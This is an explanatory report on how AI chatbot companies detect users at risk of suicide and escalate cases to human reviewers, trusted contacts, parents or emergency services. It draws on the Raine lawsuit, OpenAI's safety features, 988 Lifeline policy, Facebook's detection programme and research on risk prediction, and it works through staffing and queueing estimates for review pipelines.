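Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company's software had detected the danger and nobody had acted on it. According to Tech Policy Press, they say the system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. In a passage of the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review. They allege that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

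OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

If the family's figures are right, the classifier detected the risk. Even a company that ignored every score below 90% would have had 23 chances to look at his account, but it would have needed to group the flags by user for a reviewer to see the pattern. OpenAI's defence also suggests a useful rule, which is that a person should read the conversation once a chatbot has told the same user to seek help ten times with no sign that he has done so. Repeating the advice probably won't help by then. We can't tell from the complaint how many other users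 had similar scores and came to no harm, which a company would need to know before setting such a rule.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 7 May, describes an optional feature that lets adults name a trusted contact in their settings. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. If they decline, the user can name someone else. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

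Months later, the student writes to ChatGPT about ending her life. If OpenAI's automated system detects a possible serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells her that the company may notify her sister, encourages her to contact her sister herself, and suggests ways to begin. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. If they decide there may be a serious safety concern, the sister gets a short email, text or in-app message. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks her to check in with the student, and links to advice on difficult conversations. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

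People review every alert before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour. That is quick for a message to a relative but far too slow for someone who has already taken an overdose, so an alert can't replace an ambulance. OpenAI also has to meet this target at 4 a.m. on a Sunday, when the relative may be asleep. It hasn't said how often it does.

The warning is fair to the student, who may prefer to tell her sister in her own words. It could also make her stop writing or remove her sister from the settings before the reviewers finish, and OpenAI does not explain what the reviewers would do then. Leaving out the transcript is also sensible, since she agreed to let her sister know about a crisis, and her conversations may contain many other things she would never show her family. But the sister can't tell from such a brief message whether to phone tomorrow or drive over now.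 Reviewers could choose between two wordings, one of which asks the contact to reach the user immediately.

Reviewers should also check what the user has written about the contact before sending an alert. A woman may have named her husband as her contact two years ago and be writing tonight because he hit her. Alerting him could put her in more danger, so reviewers need the authority to withhold the alert.

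Consent makes Trusted Contact much easier to defend than a similar earlier app. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched an app that alerted Twitter users when someone they followed posted messages suggesting suicidal thoughts. *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence* recounts an almost immediate backlash over privacy and surveillance. The people whose posts triggered the alerts had not chosen who would receive them, and a follower could as easily be a bully as a friend. Requiring consent also means that Trusted Contact protects only people who set it up, and someone who hides her despair from everyone she knows may be among the least likely to do so.

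### Parental alerts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can change some of the teenager's settings but cannot read the teenager's conversations. If the automated system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message, push notification or all three. The notification includes only the information needed to keep the teenager safe.

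A teenager has less say over who is alerted than an adult using Trusted Contact, because the alert goes to the linked parent instead of someone the teenager picked for the purpose. The parent is usually the right person to tell, because they can stay with the child through the night, lock away medicines and call a doctor. But some teenagers are in distress because of a parent, and others have told a chatbot about a pregnancy or their sexuality because they could not tell anyone at home. A reviewer should look for signs of abuse before sending an alert, and should leave out the reason for the distress unless the parent needs to know it. When the parent seems to be the danger, the reviewer needs someone else to contact, such as a child protection specialist.

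"Acute distress" could also range from a plan to die to a bad night after a break-up. If parents receive alerts about ordinary misery, they may start ignoring them, and teenagers may move to a chatbot their parents don't know about. OpenAI calls these alerts rare but has not published how many it sends.

Meta uses a simpler trigger on Instagram. According to Meta's *Suicide prevention*, the app notifies a supervising parent when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period. Meta does not mention anyone reviewing these alerts before they are sent. A count of searches is easy to explain to families, but it can't distinguish a teenager in danger from one who is worried about a friend.

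### How the 988 Lifeline handles imminent risk

Crisis lines have had to decide for decades when to send help to someone who doesn't want it. The non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health administers the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres. The Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone who makes contact whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. The accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation.

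If the person has had thoughts of suicide, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability, and the "buffers", such as reasons for living, that hold them back. Risk is imminent if the counsellor believes the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless someone acts. The guide distinguishes this from an attempt in progress, in which the person has already done something intended to cause death or capable of causing it.

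After either finding, the counsellor first tries to agree with the person on the least invasive plan that will keep them safe. A relative might stay the night, or a mobile crisis team might bring mental health workers to them. The counsellor sends police or an ambulance without consent only as a last resort, but must do so if the person remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety, or if an attempt is already under way.

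A supervisor must be available whenever a centre is open, and 988 Lifeline would ideally have counsellors get a supervisor's approval before they request a dispatch. Approval from a colleague of the same rank doesn't count. The centre must then confirm that responders reached the person, and record what it did if it could not. A supervisor also reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours and with the counsellor present. The review form covers whether the counsellor listened, tried to agree on a safety plan, sought consent and exhausted the other options.

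An AI company could copy the supervisor, the follow-up and the review almost unchanged, but not the opening questions, because its reviewers don't talk to users.

### How often crisis lines send help, and with what result

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) analysed reports from 988 Lifeline centres between late 2019 and 2023. In the larger of its two main samples, counsellors sent emergency services in response to 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls (2%). Callers had agreed in 16,779 of these cases and had not agreed in 16,402 (about 0.8% of all calls). In the other 5,578, responders could not find the person, and the records don't show whether the caller had agreed.

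The 988 Lifeline says that over half of its dispatches happen with the caller's consent, but in this sample that is true only after excluding the people responders never found. Responders failed to find about one person in seven, even though a counsellor had been talking to the caller and could have asked for an address. An AI company working from billing details or an internet address might do worse.

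Centres also vary widely in how often they send help. In a 2007 sample of 42,242 calls, one centre sent help on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Some centres may have received more desperate callers, but Drapeau also blames a definition of imminent risk that leaves much to the counsellor's judgement. Reviewers may differ even more because they have only a transcript, whereas counsellors can question the caller.

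Studies he summarises show that counsellors can reduce the risk of suicide by talking with callers. Madelyn Gould and colleagues examined 491 imminent-risk calls to eight centres in 2012. Counsellors judged that they had reduced the risk enough to make a rescue unnecessary on 192 calls, and they sent emergency services on fewer than half of the 491. But counsellors can also hold back too long. When Brian Mishara and colleagues monitored calls in 2003 and 2004, they heard 33 involving suicide attempts. Emergency services went to six of the callers, eight changed their minds, and in ten cases the counsellor took no steps towards a rescue. The Lifeline wrote its rules on imminent risk partly because of these findings.

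These figures don't measure how many lives the dispatches saved, because centres recorded whether they sent help but not what happened to the person afterwards. The harms are also hard to count. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research linking police involvement in such crises to arrests, injuries and shootings. Even Vibrant Emotional Health's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2022) describes the value of police in preventing suicide as questionable. Fear of the police may also keep people from calling. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital.

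A company that phoned 988 about a user would be a third party, like a worried neighbour. The Lifeline's counsellors ask third parties for the person's contact details and try to reach the person directly, for example through a three-way call. They also send emergency services more often when a third party calls. In a later study by Gould and colleagues, 58% of third-party calls about imminent risk led to contact with emergency services, and uncertainty about whether an attempt was under way made that contact more likely. A call to 988 may well lead to a police visit, so reviewers should not assume it is the gentle option.

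### Facebook's suicide detection programme

Years before ChatGPT existed, Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (November 2017) announced that software would look for posts and live videos in which someone might be expressing suicidal thoughts. The company assigned more reviewers to such cases and tried to have specialists available at any hour to call the authorities, according to Fortune (2017). In the month before the announcement, the software's flags had led responders to make more than 100 welfare checks.

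Facebook's classifier examined a post's wording, the time and day it was posted, and its comments (Facebook, 2018). A comment such as "Tell me where you are" suggested more danger than "Call anytime". A member of the Community Operations team then read the post and decided whether to show the user support resources. Facebook sent the most worrying cases to a second review for possible in-person intervention. If those reviewers saw imminent danger, they could contact local emergency services.

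Reviewers' decisions also shaped the software. Early versions flagged too many people who joked that homework made them want to die. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains that engineers solved this by training the classifier on posts that users had reported and reviewers had dismissed. This was a clever use of reviewers' decisions, but if reviewers regularly missed some kind of distress, the classifier would have learned to miss it too. Facebook does not describe using what responders found at people's homes to correct for this.

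In November 2018 Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, told MPR News that the company's system for predicting suicide risk had produced 3,500 reports in a year, or about ten a day (*Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, 2018). Facebook had not deployed it in Europe. The company would not say how many of these cases were real emergencies, and Davis argued that too much detail about the system could help people game it. That might justify keeping the list of suspicious phrases secret, but it's hard to see how publishing the share of visits that found someone in danger would help anyone game the system.

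In *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*, Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, criticised the programme more broadly. They regarded it as equivalent to medical research and wanted it to meet the same standards, including review by outside experts and informed consent from the people whose data it used, CBS News reported. Dan Muriello, a Facebook engineer, had already said that the company was not trying to make diagnoses, only to get information to the right people quickly. But a hospital testing a new way to decide whom to visit at home would need ethical approval even if it didn't call the decision a diagnosis.

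In a reply to another critic, Mason Marks, the legal scholar James Toomey called the demand for medical-style regulation misguided and alarmist (*On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*). If people would have died while Facebook waited for approval, the delay would also have done harm. But Facebook never published the results that would show whether they would have died.

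Meta (formerly Facebook) still runs the programme, using software to find and prioritise posts, videos and livestreams on Facebook and Instagram. Its reviewers ask emergency services to carry out welfare checks when they think harm is imminent. Meta says these checks have saved lives, but its description of the programme does not include how many were requested or what responders found. For people who confide in its AI chatbots, the company describes only guidance towards helplines and professional organisations, so the same message may lead to a welfare check if posted on Instagram but not if sent privately to Meta's AI.

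### Why suicide is so hard to predict

Any company that sends help based on a risk assessment is relying on a prediction, and researchers have found that predictions of suicide are poor. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that individual risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time.

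Clinicians consider several factors, so a fairer test would combine them. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Matthew Large and colleagues that did this for psychiatric patients. Over about five years, 5.5% of the patients rated high-risk died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The rating was clearly somewhat informative, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients who did had not been rated high-risk.

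Predictions of suicide get worse over the short periods that matter to a reviewer. Teismann and colleagues show this by applying Large's accuracy figures, a sensitivity of 56% and a false alarm rate of 21%, to patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital. About 57 of every 100,000 such patients would die by suicide in the first week. The assessment would identify about 32 of them, but it would also flag roughly 21,000 patients who would not die that week, which is some 660 false alarms for each correct one. The ratio is about 77 over a year and about 4,600 over a single day. These figures are modeled rather than measured. The ratio would be even worse among ordinary chatbot users, because recently discharged patients are one of the highest-risk groups in psychiatry.

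Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and found the algorithms no better than traditional risk scales at predicting these outcomes. Even if a positive result raised the odds of suicide tenfold, only about 0.1% of the people flagged in a general population would die by suicide within a year.

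Most of the studies relied on health records and examined outcomes months or years later, whereas a reviewer may be reading what someone wrote ten minutes ago. Fresh messages could well be more informative, but suicidal thoughts alone are weaker evidence of suicide risk than most people would expect. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* cites two meta-analyses of psychiatric patients in which the odds of suicide were less than three times as high among those with suicidal thoughts as among those without. Such thoughts can also rise and fall within hours, so a reviewer's judgement may be out of date by the time anyone acts on it.

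England's national guidelines tell clinicians not to use ratings of low, medium or high risk to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. A company should be equally wary of sorting users this way. Reviewers would do better to record what the user has said and done, what the user seems to need, and which response could provide it.

### Should a company call emergency services without consent?

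One argument for calling emergency services is that death is irreversible, while the wish to die often passes. Vibrant Emotional Health defends involuntary rescues by arguing that people at risk are typically ambivalent about dying, so someone who refuses help may later want it. A chatbot company may also be the only one that knows a person is at risk. Nobody in Sophie Rottenberg's life could have called an ambulance for her, because she had told only ChatGPT. Her mother, Laura Reiley, later asked in a newspaper article whether chatbots should have to report such conversations.

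Trans Lifeline, a crisis line for transgender people, calls in *The Problem With 988* (2024) for an end to all interventions without consent and for more investment in care that people agree to. The harm extends beyond the person the police visit. Marks told MPR News that Facebook users might stop talking openly about suicide if they feared the police, much as Justice Clark had feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists.

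The research on prediction strengthens this objection when a company acts on a forecast. If reviewers sent police to everyone they rated as high-risk, nearly all the visits would be to people who were not about to die. The research matters much less when a user writes that she has already taken an overdose, because the reviewer must decide whether to believe her but doesn't have to predict what she will do.

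Teismann and colleagues discuss two other grounds that clinicians have proposed for acting. The first is precaution, which holds that when a threat to life is plausible and serious, helpers should respond in proportion to what is already happening, without claiming to know who will die. The second is capacity, meaning a person's ability to understand a decision, weigh it and express a choice. On this view, nobody should override a suicidal person who can still do these things, however great the danger appears. A reviewer can't assess capacity properly from a transcript, but messages that become confused after a reported overdose are strong evidence that capacity is failing.

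A policy of never calling emergency services is therefore hard to defend. It would require a reviewer to read that a user had taken an overdose and was losing consciousness, and do nothing but display a phone number. A company should call without the user's consent when the user credibly reports an attempt in progress, or is about to make one and can't be persuaded to accept other help. It should ask for an ambulance or, where one exists, a mobile crisis team, although the local emergency service may send police anyway. A senior colleague should approve the call unless the user might not survive the wait.

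The harder case is a user who writes at 2 a.m. that she has what she needs and will do it tonight, and then stops replying. She may be dying or she may have fallen asleep, and the reviewer who opens the conversation at 2.40 can't tell which. Under the 988 Lifeline's rules, a counsellor would first try to re-engage her. A company could do the same with a message asking directly whether she has hurt herself and offering to connect her to a counsellor immediately. If she has a trusted contact, a reviewer could phone that person, who might reach her within minutes. If neither answers and the company knows where she is, it should call for help, even though responders will sometimes wake someone who was never going to act.

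## Working out how many cases reach people and how many reviewers are needed

A reviewer may open a suicidal user's 2 a.m. message forty minutes later or the next afternoon, depending on how many other flags are waiting and how many people are reading them. Before hiring anyone, a company can estimate how many flags to expect and how many reviewers it needs if it knows how many conversations it handles, what share of them involve a real risk, how often its classifier is wrong and how long a case takes to read. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough of these figures for outsiders to make this estimate, so the worked example below and its variations use invented ones.

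### From ten million conversations to 330 staff

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are serious. Its classifier correctly flags 90% of these, or 900. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000, or 9,999. Reviewers therefore receive about 10,900 flags a day, of which about 8% are correct (the classifier's precision).

At six minutes each, each day's flags take 1,090 hours to read. A reviewer might read for only 5.5 hours of a shift, since long exposure to this material causes mistakes and distress, so the company needs 198 reviewers at work every day. Each works five days in seven, which raises the number to 277. If they spend 15% of their working days on leave, the company needs 277 / 0.85, or about 330 reviewers. It would also need managers, trainers and clinical advisers.

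The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Flags a day | Precision | Serious cases not flagged | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,899 | 8% | 100 | 326 |
| Twice as many serious conversations | 11,798 | 15% | 200 | 353 |
| Stricter threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 5,800 | 14% | 200 | 174 |
| Looser threshold: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.3% | 30,947 | 3% | 50 | 927 |
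| Ten minutes per flag | 10,899 | 8% | 100 | 544 |
| Four reading hours per shift | 10,899 | 8% | 100 | 449 |

The number of people in danger hardly affects the size of the team. Twice as many serious conversations would require only 27 more staff, because reviewers spend most of their time on harmless ones. The classifier's threshold matters far more, since the looser setting finds 50 more serious cases a day but requires 600 more reviewers to read the extra false alarms.

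### How OpenAI's prevalence figures affect the sum

The base rate depends on what a company counts as serious. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one of these groups.

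The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the 0.15% into 1.2 million people a week, and NPR later put the figure at 1.35 million. If OpenAI had reviewers spend six minutes a week on one conversation from each of those 1.35 million people, it would need about 5,800 reviewers, even if its classifier never raised a false alarm. No company has described a team close to that size for this work.

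OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change its estimates. It does not give the sensitivity or precision of the system that produced them, so the true share of users could be higher or lower than 0.15%.

A company therefore has to reserve human review for a narrower group, such as users who describe an attempt in progress or a plan for the next few days, and rely on automated responses for the rest. OpenAI is adding more automated responses for violence and plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone fixates on harming others, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI reported over 200 police referrals in a quarter, or a little more than two a day, so only a tiny fraction of flagged conversations can lead to a referral.

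The number of cases also depends on whether the company counts messages, conversations or users. The 377 flagged messages in the Raine complaint would be 377 cases if counted by message, possibly spread among dozens of reviewers, but only one if counted by user. Reading that one case would take far longer than six minutes.

### Adding a second filter

Few companies would want to employ 330 people to read mostly harmless conversations. A second filter, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation instead of scoring one message, could check each flag before a person does. If this filter keeps 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 1,810 cases a day, of which 45% are serious, and the company needs 54 staff. But the filter also discards 90 serious cases a day that a person would otherwise have seen.

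Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 80% of the serious cases they see, the whole system catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 of the original 1,000, or 648. Of the 352 it misses, the classifier never flagged 100, the filter discarded 90, and reviewers read and dismissed 162. A company that published only its classifier's 90% sensitivity would greatly overstate how many serious cases the system catches.

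Multiplying the rates for each stage is valid only if the company measures each rate on the cases that reach that stage. Reviewers who recognise 95% of textbook examples in training may do much worse on a real queue.

The filter doesn't have to be so strict. The next table adds a gentler setting.

| Filter | Cases a day | Staff | Serious cases caught by the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,899 | 326 | 720 |
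| Gentle: keeps 98% of true flags and 30% of false ones | 3,882 | 116 | 706 |
| Strict: keeps 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones | 1,810 | 54 | 648 |

Moving from the strict filter to the gentle one requires 62 more staff and catches 58 more serious cases a day, which looks well worth the money. Removing the gentle filter too requires another 210 staff and catches only 14 more serious cases a day.

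Making reviewers more accurate may be a cheaper way to catch serious cases than hiring more of them. If the company kept the strict filter but raised its reviewers' sensitivity from 80% to 90%, it would catch 81 more serious cases a day, whereas abolishing the filter would catch 72 more and require 272 extra staff. Even if reviewers needed twelve minutes per case instead of six to reach 90%, the company would need only 54 more people.

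### Why averages mislead

With the strict filter, reviewers receive 1,810 cases a day, an average of about 75 an hour. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case clears ten an hour, so eight people reading at once can keep up with the average, but users don't write at a steady rate.

Suppose cases arrive one evening at 151 an hour, double the average rate, and the company has 12 reviewers on duty. That is 50% more reviewers than the average rate requires, but together they clear only 120 cases an hour. After four hours they are 123 cases behind, and a new case waits just over an hour. If arrivals then drop back to the average, the reviewers need almost three more hours to clear the backlog. New cases would therefore face a queue for nearly seven hours because of a four-hour peak, though the company's daily total might look quite ordinary.

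Queues form even when the average rate doesn't change, because cases sometimes arrive in clusters. Call centres predict waits with the Erlang C formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. At 75 cases an hour, the queue would keep growing with seven reviewers. The formula gives an average wait of about 11 minutes with eight, two minutes with nine and less than one minute with ten.

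The estimate of 54 staff is too low because it provides only enough reading time for the average day. Keeping one person reading at every hour of the week takes about seven employees, under the same assumptions about shifts and leave. Keeping nine people reading at all hours would take 65 employees, and keeping twelve would take 86.

The six-minute average is misleading as well. If harmless cases take five minutes and serious ones take 18, the average is about six minutes before the strict filter, when 92% of flags are harmless. After the filter, nearly half the cases are serious and the average rises to almost 11 minutes. A manager who measured reading times before installing the filter would therefore hire 54 staff when the company needs 98.

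### Priority queues and on-call cover

A priority queue sends the most urgent cases to reviewers first. Suppose the company's software ranks 30 of the 151 cases that arrive each hour as urgent. Twelve reviewers together finish a case every 30 seconds, so an urgent case usually waits less than about a minute, even during the surge. But after four hours there are still 123 cases in the queue, and if the surge continues, a new case ranked as less urgent will wait about 80 minutes, instead of 60 in an ordinary queue. A suicidal user whom the software wrongly ranks as less urgent would therefore wait longer than in an ordinary queue. To limit this risk, the company can move cases up as they age and rank a user again whenever they send a new message.

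Crisis Text Line, an American charity that supports people by text message, has used such a queue for years. Its founder, Nancy Lublin, said in a radio interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020) that an algorithm orders the queue by severity, a volunteer counsellor with about 30 hours of training replies, and paid supervisors with relevant master's degrees watch every conversation. According to *Data Philosophy*, the algorithm assesses suicide risk from a texter's first few messages, marks those at high risk "code orange" and moves them to the front. During a US presidential election, when the service received eight times its normal volume, high-risk texters still waited only 39 seconds on average.

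Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes another surge. On 1 December 2017, a viral Instagram post brought in a record number of texters, one of whom wrote that they had just taken an overdose. The algorithm moved the message to the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services located the texter within an hour. Hundreds of volunteers had logged on that evening to help, so the ranking doesn't fully explain the speed of the response.

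Crisis Text Line trained a later version on the opening messages of texters whom counsellors classified as high-risk after the conversation. The charity's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports 90.2% accuracy on more than 45,000 new conversations, with 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate than before. Accuracy is a poor measure of such a system because, if only 5% of texters were at high risk, software that rated nobody as high-risk would be 95% accurate. The two reductions are more informative, but without the starting rates we can't tell how many high-risk texters the new version still missed.

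An AI company could copy the ranking more easily than the training data, because its reviewers never talk to the people whose risk they rate. If the algorithm underrates a texter, they wait longer but stay in the queue, whereas a user whose case is filtered out never reaches a person. A company could reduce that risk by using its language model to order cases and closing only those rated harmless with the highest confidence.

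Putting urgent messages first can save hours of waiting. Researchers at Stanford built Crisis Message Detector 1, which picks out worrying messages from patients to clinicians and moves them up the queue. It cut waiting times from ten hours to under ten minutes, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

Changing the order of cases doesn't give reviewers more time to read them, so a company also needs reviewers on call. If four extra reviewers started an hour into the evening surge, they would raise capacity to 160 cases an hour and keep the longest wait to about 12 minutes. The company should call them in when the oldest urgent case has waited too long, for example ten minutes, because the surge may be over by the time the daily total looks high.

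### How quickly the 988 Lifeline answers

The 988 Lifeline has published its waiting times for years, which AI companies have not done for their review queues. The US Government Accountability Office's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that the Lifeline's monthly volume rose by about 90% from July 2022 to September 2025, while the average time to answer a call stayed between 31 and 39 seconds. Waits for texts and chats varied much more, with monthly averages ranging from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts and from 27 seconds to more than four minutes for chats.

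Officials attributed the long waits of June and July 2024 to a surge in texts and chats. They also said that counsellors take longer to become free because written conversations last longer than calls, and that some states don't staff local text and chat services around the clock. Reviewers also work from text and would be just as vulnerable to a surge that brought longer conversations.

In September 2025 the network's counsellors answered about 90% of calls overall, but the rate in individual states ranged from about 57% to 100%. Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026) reports that the state's average time to answer fell from 46 seconds in July 2022 to 17 seconds in June 2026, while the share of contacts answered within the state rose from 68% to 93%.

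If a local centre doesn't answer a call within two minutes, or a text or chat within five, the Lifeline sends it to a national backup centre. Officials chose these limits to keep waits short while giving local counsellors, who know which services are nearby, a chance to answer. An AI company could similarly send a case to a specialist first, such as someone trained in child protection, and then to any qualified reviewer if the specialist hasn't started on it within a fixed time.

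Spanish speakers do not have this backup because the national centres work only in English, so their contacts have no maximum waiting time. Small language teams are a problem for AI companies too. If one Portuguese-speaking reviewer receives five cases an hour and can clear ten, Erlang C predicts an average wait of six minutes, even though the reviewer is idle half the time. When nine reviewers share the main queue, they are busier, but people wait only about two minutes. Covering Portuguese at all hours would take about seven employees. Machine translation would let the company share cases among more reviewers, but a translated joke or threat may be harder to judge.

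A published waiting time also depends on when the clock starts. *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the service, counts the wait from when a person has chosen a service from the menu and the system has routed the contact, so time spent listening to the menu is excluded. An AI company could similarly start its clock when a case reaches a reviewer's queue, which would leave out the time the classifier and filter took. The user's risk begins earlier, so the company should measure from the message that caused the flag. It should also publish how long the slowest 5% of urgent cases waited, because a good average can hide a few dangerous delays.

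Forecasting also helps. The Lifeline's administrator used federal money to build a dashboard that predicts each state's future call volume and staffing needs. An official in one state told the Government Accountability Office that it had helped the state plan for growth. AI companies have detailed records of when people use their products, so they should be able to predict demand on an ordinary Sunday night even more accurately, though a viral post or a celebrity's suicide is harder to forecast.

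### Using a language model between the classifier and the reviewer

Researchers are working on more careful versions of the second filter. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a division of labour that separates easy cases from hard ones, which involve conflicting values, cultural context or ambiguous intent. In hard cases, a language model gives a human expert reasons instead of a verdict. It can also point out the relevant clauses of the company's policy, so the reviewer does not have to search a long rulebook. If this cut the average reading time from six minutes to five, it would reduce the 326 staff in the example without a filter by about 54. But a persuasive explanation can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer, so a company would have to check accuracy as well as speed.

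Dividing cases between the model and human reviewers depends on identifying which cases are hard for the model. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to predict, from signs in a language model's output, when its moderation decision is likely to be wrong. The second model considers how serious each kind of mistake would be and sends a case to a person when the risk justifies it. It also indicates why the language model may be failing. The paper reports that, in a real moderation workflow, this method produced better results than existing measures of uncertainty.

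Whether a filter should close a case without human review depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If a filter is 97% sure a conversation is harmless, it would be right to close it when the worst outcome is a rude comment staying online, but a person should read it when the other 3% is the chance that someone is about to attempt suicide. The filter may also share the classifier's weaknesses, especially if a company builds both from the same model. For example, both might misread a teenager's slang for suicide and still give the wrong answer a high confidence score.

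### Learning when to send a case to a person

Most research on this problem, which computer scientists call learning to defer, assigns a fixed penalty to asking an expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue. In its setup, a language model answers each question and gives a confidence level, which can come from how often several of its attempts agree. The system then either accepts the answer or sends the question to an expert. Each wrong answer and each expert review adds a penalty, as does every round that a question waits in the queue.

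The best policy is to defer to a reviewer when the expected cost of a wrong answer, *c*(1 − *h*), exceeds the full cost of review, *M*, which includes the delay that the new case causes. Here *c* is the cost of an error and *h* is the chance that the answer is right. The threshold for deferring depends on the backlog because *M* does.

For example, suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 5, each waiting case costs 1 per round, and experts finish a case every two rounds on average. If we ignore later arrivals, *M* is 6 when the queue is empty, so the system should defer any answer less than 94% likely to be right. When 20 cases are waiting, *M* rises to 46, and the system should defer only answers less than 54% likely to be right.

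That is sensible for homework questions but alarming for suicide risk, because a user's chance of reaching a person would depend on how busy the evening was. Raising the penalty for errors in the formula could prevent this. With a penalty of 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls only from 99.94% to 99.54% as the queue grows, so even the flags that the strict filter discarded, about 1% of which were serious, would still go to a reviewer. A company that sets a high enough penalty for missed cases should respond to a long queue by calling in more people, and should be reluctant to close more cases automatically.

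At first, the system in the paper has no measure of how reliable each confidence level is. It receives the right answer only when an expert finishes reviewing a question, so it gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. If its early estimates were too high, it could stop sending questions to experts, and the error would never be corrected. The algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the language model's accuracy, which rises towards the true value as experts return their answers. When the right decisions are clear-cut, its extra loss compared with the ideal policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

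Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account greatly improved the results when experts were slow, and made no difference when they could answer every question before the next arrived. They did not test it on moderation. They assumed that experts are always right and that delay is equally harmful for every question, neither of which would hold there. Reviewers miss serious cases, and a user who has taken an overdose can't wait as long as one who is vaguely threatening a neighbour. The researchers also describe a 2025 model by Lykouris and Weng that is closer to what an AI company has to do. In it, the system learns to classify cases while controlling which ones people review and in what order.

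The problem of learning only from deferred cases applies to the second filter. If reviewers never see what it discards, the company can't know whether that includes 90 serious cases a day or 300. Reviewers could read a random one in 50 of the discarded flags, which in the example is about 180 a day. This would take five or six extra staff, who would find roughly 54 of the filter's mistakes a month if they recognised them all. Random sampling would work far less well for conversations the classifier never flagged. Only about one in 100,000 of those is serious, so a reviewer would have to read for about 10,000 hours to find one.

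## Choosing who does the reviewing and how they are employed

Reviewers have different skills, which the staffing estimates above did not account for. A reviewer who can tell a joke from a suicidal message may not be able to judge whether the fired man is planning an attack, and neither skill helps with the laws on giving messages to the police. A company must also decide whether to employ reviewers itself or pay an outsourcing firm to supply them. That choice affects what an hour of review costs and whether a worried reviewer can get anyone to act.

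### Which skills each tier needs

Much of the first tier's work is closing false alarms. Generalists can do this if they know the company's rules, read carefully and recognise fiction, slang and sarcasm. They are also the easiest people to hire. However, they are more likely than specialists to miss indirect signs of suicide risk, such as a user calmly asking how to leave her dog to a neighbour.

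People who have worked on a crisis line should catch more of these signs, because they have practice judging a person's intent, capability and reasons for living. Many have no clinical licence. In a survey of US states for NRI's *Behavioral Health Call Centers and 988 Implementation* (2021), 37 reported that some of their Lifeline counsellors lacked one. Their main skill is conversation, so they would be much more useful at a company that let them message a user or phone a trusted contact.

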